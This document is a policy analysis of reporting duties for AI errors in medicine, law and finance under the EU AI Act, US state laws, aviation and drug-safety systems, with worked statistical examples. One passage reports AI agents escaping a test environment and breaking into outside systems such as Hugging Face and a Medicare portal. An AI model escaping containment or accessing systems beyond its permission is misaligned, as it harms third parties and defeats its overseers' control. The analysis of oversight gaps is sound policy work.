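The word "indirectly" matters for language models because most of the harm they do in professional work happens when somebody makes a decision based on their output. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a vendor's guide to the Act, gives the example of a physician who harms a patient by acting on an incorrect analysis from an AI system. This counts even though the physician made the final decision. By the same reasoning, the definition would cover the case of the man who was hospitalised after an assistant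 recommended daily methotrexate. If a pharmacist had stopped the prescription, the Act would not have required a report, because a near miss is not a serious incident.

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of an incident or malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. A product that runs normally but gives a wrong answer could therefore qualify, though it is doubtful that it would under the EU's rules on technology incidents in finance.

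The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which reproduces the text, gives these outer limits:

| Incident | Report due within |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of people's legal protections across several EU countries) | 2 days |
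| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. The reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital learns on 1 March that an assistant's advice injured a patient, but doesn't tell the vendor until 20 March, the wording leaves it unclear whether the vendor's report is already late.

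The report goes to a national authority in the country where the incident happened, and that authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission immediately, so reports from different countries could end up in one place. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

Meanwhile, the provider must investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule suits language models well because a provider that quietly rewords its instructions to the model may make the error impossible to reproduce.

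A provider can meet these deadlines only if it learns of the harm, so Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on its product's performance throughout the product's life, following a written plan. How much checking the plan must include is still unsettled. The Commission was supposed to impose a standard template, but a 2026 amendment replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can now fit the plan to their product, so one might compare a sample of outputs with the source documents every month while another only counts complaints.

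### Whether the duties have begun

Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment came into force, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *EU Official Journal publishes Digital Omnibus on AI, amending AI Act* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start to depend on when the standards were available, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

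The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, which kept the general start date. But Section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so on the most natural reading, Articles 72 and 73 have applied since August 2026 but do not yet cover any systems.

Official and unofficial summaries disagree about when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028. The practical result is the same for a hospital or bank, because the amendment clearly postponed the deployer's own duty, in Section 3, to tell the provider about a serious incident.

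Products already on sale when the high-risk rules take effect may stay exempt for longer. If a vendor first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027, the rules will not apply to it until its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling the same version to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Vendors change language model products so often that the exemption may not last long, but it is hard to say which changes are significant. Switching to a new foundation model probably counts as significant and rewording a prompt probably doesn't, although either can change how often the product makes mistakes.

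The guidance is late too. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September and took comments until November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the July amendment, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. The draft's examples of malfunctions could therefore still change.

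### A medical device, a credit score and a legal research tool

Once the high-risk rules apply, they will treat similar errors very differently depending on the product:

| Product | High-risk? | What the provider must report under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing assistant that is a medical device and needs outside certification | Yes, from August 2028 | Breaches of fundamental rights only |
| AI scribe that needs no outside certification | Generally not | Nothing |
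| Credit-scoring system for individuals | Yes, from December 2027 | Serious incidents, or only breaches of fundamental rights if the provider has equivalent duties under other EU law |
| Bank chatbot that answers questions about accounts | Generally not | Nothing |
| Research tool for private lawyers | No | Nothing |
| Research tool for judges | Usually, from December 2027 | Serious incidents |

If the methotrexate assistant is a certified medical device, the vendor has to report the patient's injury under EU device law, which has similar deadlines, instead of Article 73. Cuatrecasas notes that Parliament had proposed moving all regulated products out of the Act's main rules, but the final text moved only machinery, so medical devices stay under those rules.

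The AI Act also requires reports of breaches of fundamental rights, such as illegal discrimination. If the assistant gave wrong doses to women twice as often as to men, no single injury report under device law would reveal the difference, but the vendor's monitoring under Article 72 should.

Credit scoring is on the list of sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of a score that denies someone a loan. Suppose a bank builds a system that uses a language model to read applicants' bank statements, and the model mistakes maternity pay for the loss of a job. If one woman is refused a loan as a result, she has not been physically injured and her loss is hardly serious harm to property, so the bank would probably treat her case as an ordinary mistake.

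But suppose 400 applicants are on maternity leave, and the system refuses 40% of them, compared with 20% of otherwise similar people. That makes 80 extra refusals and looks like sex discrimination. Standard Intelligence gives an example of a reportable credit-scoring incident on a similar scale, in which a system rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods. Each woman sees only her own refusal, so the bank has to find the pattern. The bank built the system, so it is also the provider and would report to its financial supervisor.

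The third product, a private lawyer's research tool, isn't on the list. The entry on the administration of justice covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, and similar tools for arbitrators and mediators. If the lawyer's tool invents a precedent and this causes her client to lose his home, the vendor doesn't have to report it under Article 73. If the vendor sold the same software to a court and a judge relied on the same invented case, the ruling might breach the right to a fair trial, and the vendor might have to report the incident within 15 days.

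Treating judges' tools differently from lawyers' tools makes some sense, because a judge's decision binds people, while an opponent can check a lawyer's brief. But lawyers and people representing themselves are responsible for nearly all the known false citations. Many of them used general chatbots, which are not sold as tools for judges either.

### Developers of the most capable models

A separate duty under the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. According to act legal's *Serious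 incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The amendment did not change this duty, and enforcement formally starts in August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

A single serious injury meets the definition of a serious incident. If a model led a doctor to prescribe daily methotrexate and the patient was seriously injured, the developer might have to report the case once it found out, though developers would seldom learn of such cases.

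The best-known report so far concerns a different kind of failure, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not formally report two other cases, in which its agents used the software registry RubyGems and turned a German-language website into a message board. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw at RubyGems, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Euractiv suggests the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly.

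Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta (2026) say in *AI Goes Off Script* that it arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

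Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. A developer that isn't sure whether hacking by its agents counts as a serious incident is unlikely to volunteer a report about one doctor's prescription.

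The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office a role under Article 73. The Office will receive serious incident reports on a high-risk system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. It can inspect a provider's premises, order the provider to keep documents, and fine the provider for breaking any applicable rule in the Act.

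The exceptions exclude most professional products from this central collection of reports on errors by language models. Reports on medical devices, on financial firms' own credit-scoring systems and on tools for judges will still go to national authorities. For example, a model developer that built a credit-scoring tool on its own model and sold it to banks would probably report to the AI Office, while a bank that built the same tool would report to its supervisor. Someone would have to combine the two sets of reports to see that both tools had the same fault.

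### State laws in the United States

Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has broken out of a test. With no firm deadline, they write, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox.

Three states have set deadlines for developers of the most capable models:

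| Law | In force from | Report due within |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | 72 hours |

California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four situations:

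1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

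A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Fischer and Presta say that the New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition.

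In the methotrexate case, the model gave a wrong answer to a doctor's question, which meets none of these criteria. Nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and it did not deliberately deceive anyone. Even if the same fault put 60 patients in 60 different hospitals, the developer would not have to report it. The total would pass 50, but the harm would have come from separate prescriptions and not from a weapon, an attack or an escape. The 24-hour deadline would not apply either, because it covers only incidents that already count as critical.

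Fabricated citations are even further from the threshold. The penalty in *Couvrette*, the dispute over an Oregon winery, was about $110,000. Roughly 9,000 penalties of that size would add up to $1 billion, but each would come from a separate incident.

A high threshold makes sense for a law about catastrophes, because an emergency office that received a report of every false citation would have more trouble finding the report of a stolen model. But the definition may be too narrow even for that purpose, since Fischer and Presta find that no breakout by an AI agent so far has clearly met it.

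Lowering the reporting threshold would not produce many more reports of errors in professional work, because these laws require the developer to report, and the developer rarely learns what happened to a patient or client. Adding AI scribes and lawyers' research tools to the EU's list of high-risk systems would probably do more, since vendors would then have to monitor their products and report the harm they found.

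## Why people report errors or stay silent

The new AI laws cover so few errors in professional work that most reports will have to come from people who choose to send them. Suppose a doctor reopens a note she signed last month and sees that the AI scribe left out an allergy. She can correct the record in a minute. Reporting the error would take longer and could hurt her, as it could a lawyer or financial adviser in a similar position:

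| | Doctor: allergy missing from a signed note | Lawyer: invented case in a filed brief | Adviser: wrong summary behind a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A form after clinic, perhaps 15 minutes | Hours to correct the brief and tell the court and client | A form and a review of the client's file |
| Liability | Possible evidence for a patient who sues | A negligence claim or the opponent's fees | Compensation, usually from the firm |
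| Discipline | Review by the hospital or medical board | Referral to the bar | Action by the firm or regulator |
| Reputation | Colleagues learn that she missed it | Her name in a public ruling | The client may leave |
| Chance of a fix | Unknown, and she may never hear | Small unless somebody tells the vendor | Better if the firm controls the product's settings |

When professionals have relied on a model's work, a report about the product is also a report about them. A doctor who catches an omission in a model's draft before signing it has no mistake of her own to admit, but she also has little reason to report it. If she finds the omission a month later, her report would be more useful because it would show that her review had failed too, but she would have more to lose by sending it.

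In the invented example of 100,000 notes, doctors corrected 250 serious errors before signing. Reporting them all at 15 minutes each would take about 63 hours a year across the hospital group. That is little time for what the vendor could learn, but each doctor would give up her time mostly to help other doctors' patients. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, warns that hospitals and companies won't widely adopt surveillance that is too costly or burdensome for staff.

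### How many drug reactions go unreported

The best evidence on how often professionals stay silent comes from drug safety. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies estimated how many reactions had occurred, using methods such as searching patients' records, and compared this with the number doctors had reported. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

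Serious reactions fared only somewhat better. In 19 studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was still 85%.

The 94% is the share of known or estimated reactions that never reached the reporting system. It leaves out any that the thorough search also missed. It probably includes some that the treating doctor never connected with the drug, so it doesn't measure only reluctance to report. The closest equivalent in the scribe example is the 97% of discovered errors (145 out of 150) that nobody reported.

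An analyst can't use the median under-reporting rate to estimate the number of reactions from the number of reports, because the rate varies too much between studies. In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, so ten reports could mean anywhere from about 56 to 500 reactions.

Fear of blame is only one reason people stay silent. In *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2009), Elena Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals don't report. The mistaken belief that only severe reactions need reporting appeared in 95% of the studies, lethargy, including lack of time, in 77%, and fear of looking ridiculous for reporting a suspicion in 72%. Legal protection would not help with any of these. A doctor who thinks a language model's bad draft isn't worth reporting needs to be told clearly that it is, and she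 needs a form she can complete quickly.

### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

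The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. In 1976 it handed the collection of reports to NASA, because pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It works like this:

1. A pilot who has, for example, strayed from her assigned altitude sends NASA an account, with her name and contact details on a separate strip.
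2. NASA's analysts read the account and may phone her for more detail. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards without naming her.
3. NASA returns the strip with a date stamp, which is her proof that she reported, and removes identifying details from its own copy. The account can then go into a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can't use her report to punish her. It can still find that she broke a rule, but it will waive a fine or suspension if she meets certain conditions.

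A pilot who reports a violation to NASA qualifies for a waiver of the FAA's penalty only if the violation was inadvertent, she reported it within ten days of committing it or learning about it, and she had no FAA violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or conduct that suggests she isn't competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

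Gailmard and colleagues credit the system with significantly improving aviation's safety culture, but their source is a report by the programme's own director, which is weaker evidence than an independent evaluation would be.

Immunity is valuable to pilots who report errors because the FAA might catch them anyway, for instance through radar records. Similarly, suppose a lawyer who cites a case invented by a language model has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $3,000. Immunity is worth $600 to her, far more than the 15 minutes of her time that a report takes. If a doctor has a 1% chance of losing the same amount over a patient's allergy that the model left out, immunity is worth only $30 to her. Offering immunity would probably draw more reports from lawyers than from doctors.

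A court could promise not to fine lawyers who disclose their own false citations before anyone else finds them, provided they name the tool and supply the prompt. Judges already tend to be lenient with lawyers who promptly admit a mistake, but lawyers can't count on this.

### Legal privilege for hospital reports

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses hospitals' fear that an honest report will become evidence against them. Suppose a hospital pharmacist wants to report the assistant that recommended daily methotrexate:

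1. The hospital works with a patient safety organisation, a body on a federal list that collects and analyses reports from many health providers.
2. The pharmacist enters her report in a system that the hospital keeps for this purpose.
3. Federal law makes the report privileged and confidential. With narrow exceptions, a patient who sues can't obtain it or use it in court, and a licensing board can't use it in disciplinary proceedings. The hospital may not punish the pharmacist for reporting in good faith.
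4. The organisation compares the report with others and advises its members on how to prevent the error.

The privilege protects the report and its analysis but not the underlying records. The patient's lawyer can still ask for the prescription, the medical record and any copy of the assistant's answer that the hospital keeps for ordinary purposes. The hospital also cannot use the privilege to avoid making a report that another law requires.

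The rules let a hospital share a privileged report about an FDA-regulated product with the FDA and the manufacturer. But the FDA doesn't regulate most AI scribes as devices, so this exception doesn't clearly cover their vendors. The hospital could send the vendor the faulty draft instead of the report, or use another exception, such as the one for reports with identifying details removed. A cautious lawyer might still advise against sending anything.

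Law firms have no equivalent privilege for reports about faulty software, and public sanctions work very differently from either system:

| | Aviation reports | Patient safety organisations | Court sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who made the mistake | Name removed | Name confidential | Usually named in public |
| Product | Aircraft type usually published | Known to the organisation if the report names it | Often missing |
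| Who can learn from it | Regulators, airlines and the public | Mainly participating providers | The court, the lawyers and the public |
| Benefit of coming forward | Possible waiver of a penalty | A report that is hard to use in court | Leniency, if the judge chooses |

Sanctions warn other lawyers, and the public has an interest in knowing who misled a court. But sanctions also give a lawyer who finds a false citation in her own filing a reason to correct it quietly, and the rulings that impose them seldom reach the company that could fix the tool.

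### Contracts that leave the loss with the user

A vendor has less reason to look for errors if its customers are liable for them. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health said at an event covered by Healthcare Innovation that vendors of electronic health records typically have a hold-harmless clause, in which the customer agrees not to hold the vendor responsible. He sees something similar with AI, as states pass rules that put the burden on health providers. He wants vendors and providers to share responsibility, and warns that providers will otherwise adopt fewer of these tools.

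Suppose a hospital pays $60,000 a year for an AI scribe and settles with a patient for $1 million after a missed allergy. Its contract might contain any of these terms:

- A duty to review every note, which lets the vendor argue that the hospital broke the contract.
- A cap on the vendor's liability at one year's fees, which leaves the hospital with at least $940,000 of the settlement.
- A hold-harmless clause, which could leave it with the full $1 million.
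- An indemnity in the vendor's favour, which could make the hospital pay if the patient sues the vendor as well.

Users of public chatbots may be able to recover even less. In its standard US consumer terms in 2025, OpenAI told users to check outputs and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees. A lawyer who paid $20 a month could have recovered at most $240 towards a $3,000 fine.

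Such terms can settle who pays long before a case reaches court, according to Medical Economics (2025). In the article, law professor Sara Gerke agrees that physicians and hospitals carry the burden under current law. Her team held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the US and the EU, who generally accepted final responsibility for decisions they made with AI. Most doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability without a clear defect. Some thought a surgeon who had properly followed the AI's instructions should share responsibility with others.

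Doctors and hospitals also disagree about how to divide the burden between them. According to Law360, the American Medical Association (AMA) objected to a 2024 federal rule on discrimination by clinical algorithms, and its president said that the clinician alone was now liable. This seems overstated, since the AMA's own summary of the rule describes a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce such harm. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA*, suggests that doctors could use recent guidance from hospital accreditors and an industry coalition to argue that their organisation is responsible.

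Shifting liability would not by itself produce more reports. A hospital that bears the whole loss has reason to find errors but also to avoid recording them. If the vendor bore the loss instead, it would have more reason to fix its product but also to dispute each report.

### The dispute before the FDA

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and received more than 500 (RAPS, *GenAI*). Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). On 29 October, the AMA released a framework on who should answer for failures of clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

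The telemedicine lobby group ATA Action also called for manufacturers to be held accountable. But it asked the FDA to compare a device with the care patients would realistically get without it, which in some places means waiting months or getting no care (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

The American Hospital Association had explained hospitals' reasons in an earlier FDA consultation, which MedTech Dive covered. It argued that opaque models make flaws hard to find, and that small rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor them. It wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring and wanted reports to cover risks specific to AI. But it suggested that the FDA concentrate on diagnosis and treatment rather than on decision support or administrative tools. This would leave out AI scribes, whose errors hospitals are already struggling to catch.

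Industry is less hostile to monitoring than the dispute might suggest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, foundation model providers and health systems, told the FDA that requirements, including controls after release, should rise in proportion to risk. It fears that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design products around those boundaries instead of the real risks. It also wants clear criteria, developed with industry and clinicians, and asks the FDA to decide first whether each software function is legally a device. That decision may matter most for reporting, because the duty to report covers only devices.

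In the earlier consultation, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules provide for surveillance, and that duplicating them could undermine safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that locked models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring after release. But their performance can still drift when the patients change.

Hospitals are right that the maker is better placed to investigate a fault, but the maker would still need hospitals to report what happened to patients. Making technology companies responsible would also leave unclear which company is responsible when a vendor rents its model from another. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes an FDA idea under which a foundation model's developer could give the agency confidential information about the model, but the device's sponsor would still have to show that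 the product is safe and effective.

### Mandatory reports for severe events, voluntary reports for the rest

Gailmard and colleagues propose a reporting system that could start before every question of liability is settled. At first, the main AI developers would be required to report only a narrow class of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. They would have this duty because they know the most about how their systems fail. Companies that build on the models, and people who use them, could voluntarily report less severe harms.

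One argument against a broad or vague reporting duty is that it would either discourage reporting or overwhelm the agency with poor reports. The government could instead make a narrow class of reports mandatory and widen it with experience. Under this proposal, companies that reported promptly and openly would get some protection from punishment unless they had been wilfully negligent, and might receive technical support or data on how they compare with others. Where possible, they would report through existing channels, such as the FDA's.

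If an assistant recommended a wrong dose that put a patient in hospital, reporting could be mandatory. Reporting would be voluntary for a prescription that a pharmacist stopped in time and for most fabricated citations. This scheme is weak for professional work because the duty to report falls on developers, who seldom hear about the patient. It would work better to follow device law, under which hospitals tell the vendor and the vendor tells the regulator.

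Voluntary reports are biased. Gailmard and colleagues warn of under-reporting even where the law protects reporters. Suppose two hospitals have the same AI scribe and the same error rate, but one reports 30% of the errors it traces and the other 3%. The more honest hospital will appear to have ten times the error rate. NASA warns against using the reports it collects to estimate how common a problem is. Immunity may mainly attract reports of mistakes that someone else could have detected. Two products dominate the reports on AI devices, which suggests that mandatory reporting doesn't remove bias either.

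Bias in voluntary reporting does less damage if analysts use the reports to discover kinds of error and use other data to measure how often each occurs. A vendor can learn what to test for from a single good account of an AI scribe recording a physical examination that never happened. The bias is harder to work around when a whole kind of error goes unreported. A bank is unlikely to volunteer evidence that its credit model discriminates against women, which is a good reason to make such reports mandatory even when nobody is physically hurt.

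Confidentiality can also protect firms in ways that harm the public. If a hospital has twenty privileged reports of omitted allergies, the next patient harmed may never learn that the hospital knew of the problem. In 2004, Florida voters gave patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the federal privilege to withhold incident records that state law required it to keep. Such rulings help patients but leave hospitals less certain of what they can safely write down.

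A system for reporting AI errors could reduce this conflict by withholding the identities of the reporter and the patient but publishing the product, its version and the kind of error. Vendors may object that unverified reports would damage them unfairly. Drug companies already face that risk, because the FDA publishes unverified reports that name their products.

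## Finding a pattern in the reports

Analysts can look for signs of a problem in error reports even when they don't know how often a tool was used. Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about a clinical AI tool, 40 of which concern wrong doses. Its analyst can't calculate an error rate, but she can compare the share of reports that concern wrong doses with the share for similar tools. Drug regulators do this routinely and call it disproportionality analysis.

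### Comparing the mix of reports

The analyst starts by sorting all the reports into a two-by-two table. The other tools in the invented example have 1,200 reports between them:

| | Wrong dose | Any other error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This tool | $a$ = 40 | $b$ = 160 | 200 |
| All other tools | $c$ = 60 | $d$ = 1,140 | 1,200 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of reports that concern wrong doses:

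$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{40/200}{60/1200} = 4$$

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds instead, which here are 40 to 160 for this tool and 60 to 1,140 for the others:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{40 \times 1140}{160 \times 60} = 4.75$$

Both ratios equal 1 if wrong doses make up the same share of reports for this tool as for the rest. Analysts usually look into a combination of product and error if it has at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1, according to Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. The interval for the ROR is

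$$\exp\left(\ln \text{ROR} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{a}+\tfrac{1}{b}+\tfrac{1}{c}+\tfrac{1}{d}}\right)$$

which gives 3.1 to 7.3, so the analyst would investigate.

The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of ratio, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). A low threshold produces more alerts than staff can follow up, many of them false, while a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real problems.

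### Why neither ratio is a risk

Reports leave out everyone who used a product and came to no harm, so nobody can calculate a risk from them, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains. A ratio of 4 therefore does not mean that the tool is four times as likely as the others to recommend a wrong dose. Suppose doctors received 4 million answers from this tool and 2 million from all the others combined. This tool would then have 10 reported wrong doses per million answers, a third of the others' rate of 30, despite its ratio of 4.

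The PRR also depends on how many reports there are of other problems. If the vendor had fixed a fault behind 100 of the other 160 reports before anyone ran into it, wrong doses would make up 40 of the remaining 100 reports. The PRR would be 8 instead of 4, even though the tool would be better. A tool that made ten times as many errors of every kind as its rivals could have a PRR of 1, because the mix of reports would be the same.

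*The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that more than two-thirds of researchers who published disproportionality analyses overstated or misinterpreted their findings. Drugs with higher ratios in these analyses do tend to have higher risks in epidemiological studies. But Cutroneo and colleagues describe this correlation as moderate to weak, and limited to certain kinds of known reaction, so a high ratio is mainly a reason to read the reports.

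Reading the reports can also reveal a signal that the ratio misses. In *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) found 31 reports in the WHO's VigiBase of unusual sensitivity to light in people taking montelukast, an asthma drug, slightly fewer than the 37 expected by chance. Yet experts had identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases. Fifteen named montelukast as the only suspect, and in two the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. A few wrong answers from a language model might be equally persuasive if an investigator can reproduce them from stored prompts.

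### Shrinking ratios based on a few reports

When a tool has few reports, a single one can produce a large ratio. Suppose a new tool has ten reports, one of which concerns an invented physical examination, and that this error appears in seven of the 1,400 reports overall. If the tool were typical, we would expect 10 × 7 / 1,400 = 0.05 such reports. The one observed report is 20 times that number.

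Analysts therefore shrink the ratio of observed to expected reports towards 1, the value for no effect. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, uses a simple method that adds a half to both numbers:

$$\frac{\text{observed} + 0.5}{\text{expected} + 0.5}$$

The new tool's ratio falls from 20 to 1.5/0.55, or about 2.7. For the 40 wrong doses, the expected number is 200 × 100 / 1,400 = 14.3, and the ratio hardly moves, from 2.8 to 2.7. (It starts below 4 because this calculation includes the tool's own reports when working out how common wrong doses are.)

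The two shrunken ratios are almost identical, but the new tool's is far less certain. The formula in the diabetes study puts the lower end of the interval at about 0.2 for the single report and 1.9 for the 40 wrong doses, so only the wrong doses exceed the usual threshold of 1. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1 also means that a real but rare error takes longer to detect.

### How publicity and other products distort the ratio

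Shrinkage reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct for people reporting some errors more than others. Fusaroli and colleagues give an example of publicity inflating a ratio. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent and since retracted paper had claimed a link, they found 42 reports, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Similarly, if a newspaper story about the clinical tool prompted doctors to report another 40 wrong doses from the past, the PRR would rise from 4 to 6.7 without any new errors.

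Many reports of the same problem may also come from one source. The cancer drug docetaxel seemed strongly linked to anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, with 886 reports against an expected 101. But 95% of those reports listed the same seven complaints, a combination so odd that it probably came from a single lawsuit. Removing every report with that combination left only 67, against an expected 97.

Reports about one product can also hide a problem with another. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are known to cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, and they account for 43% of VigiBase's reports of it. They made rhabdomyolysis so common in the reports on other drugs that the antidepressant venlafaxine's reports of it did not stand out until 2010. Without the statin reports, they would have stood out in 2003. In the invented example, suppose a rival tool with a well-known dosing fault adds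 300 reports, 240 of them about wrong doses. Wrong doses would then make up 300 of the other tools' 1,500 reports, or 20%, and the first tool's PRR would fall from 4 to 1.

A large number of unrelated reports has the opposite effect. If an AI scribe added 1,200 reports about billing codes, wrong doses would fall to 2.5% of the other tools' reports, and the PRR would rise to 8. One group of products can make up a large share of a real database. COVID-19 vaccines accounted for more than 10% of VigiBase's cases by July 2022, according to *Impact of the vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 campaign on disproportionality indicator* (2024).

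The ratio also reflects who uses a product and what they use it for. In VigiBase, insulin has more reports of stroke than expected (167 against 114), but people who take it have diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. When Fusaroli and colleagues looked only at reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, insulin had fewer reports of stroke than expected (81 against 166). Similarly, a tool that doctors use mainly to look up doses will attract complaints about doses. The analyst should compare it with other dosing tools, although this would leave fewer reports to work with, and one faulty tool among them could distort the comparison more.

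### Why language models are harder to compare

A language model product may change every few weeks, whereas drug analysts can usually assume that a tablet sold this year is the same as last year's. Suppose 50 of the clinical tool's 1,000 reports before an update concerned wrong doses (5%), as did 20 of the 100 reports after it (20%). Pooled, wrong doses make up 70 of 1,100 reports, for a PRR of only 1.3, which chance could easily explain. The new version alone has a PRR of 4. To separate the versions, the analyst needs a version number or at least a date on every report, and must start a new count after each update.

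Drug regulators face a milder form of this problem when a factory produces a bad batch. The European Medicines Agency suggests also watching for sudden rises in a product's reports, because a ratio based on all past reports reacts slowly to a change. This method would suit language models, but the agency warns that researchers have done little to test how well it works.

Analysts also lack a shared vocabulary for errors by language models. The agency considers a scheme for classifying events and products necessary for automated screening, and drug regulators use MedDRA to classify events. Without an equivalent for language models, one hospital may file a wrong dose under "medication error" and another under "hallucination". If hospitals filed 30 of the clinical tool's 40 wrong doses as hallucinations, while users of other tools did not, recorded wrong doses would fall to 5% of the tool's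 reports and the PRR would fall to 1.

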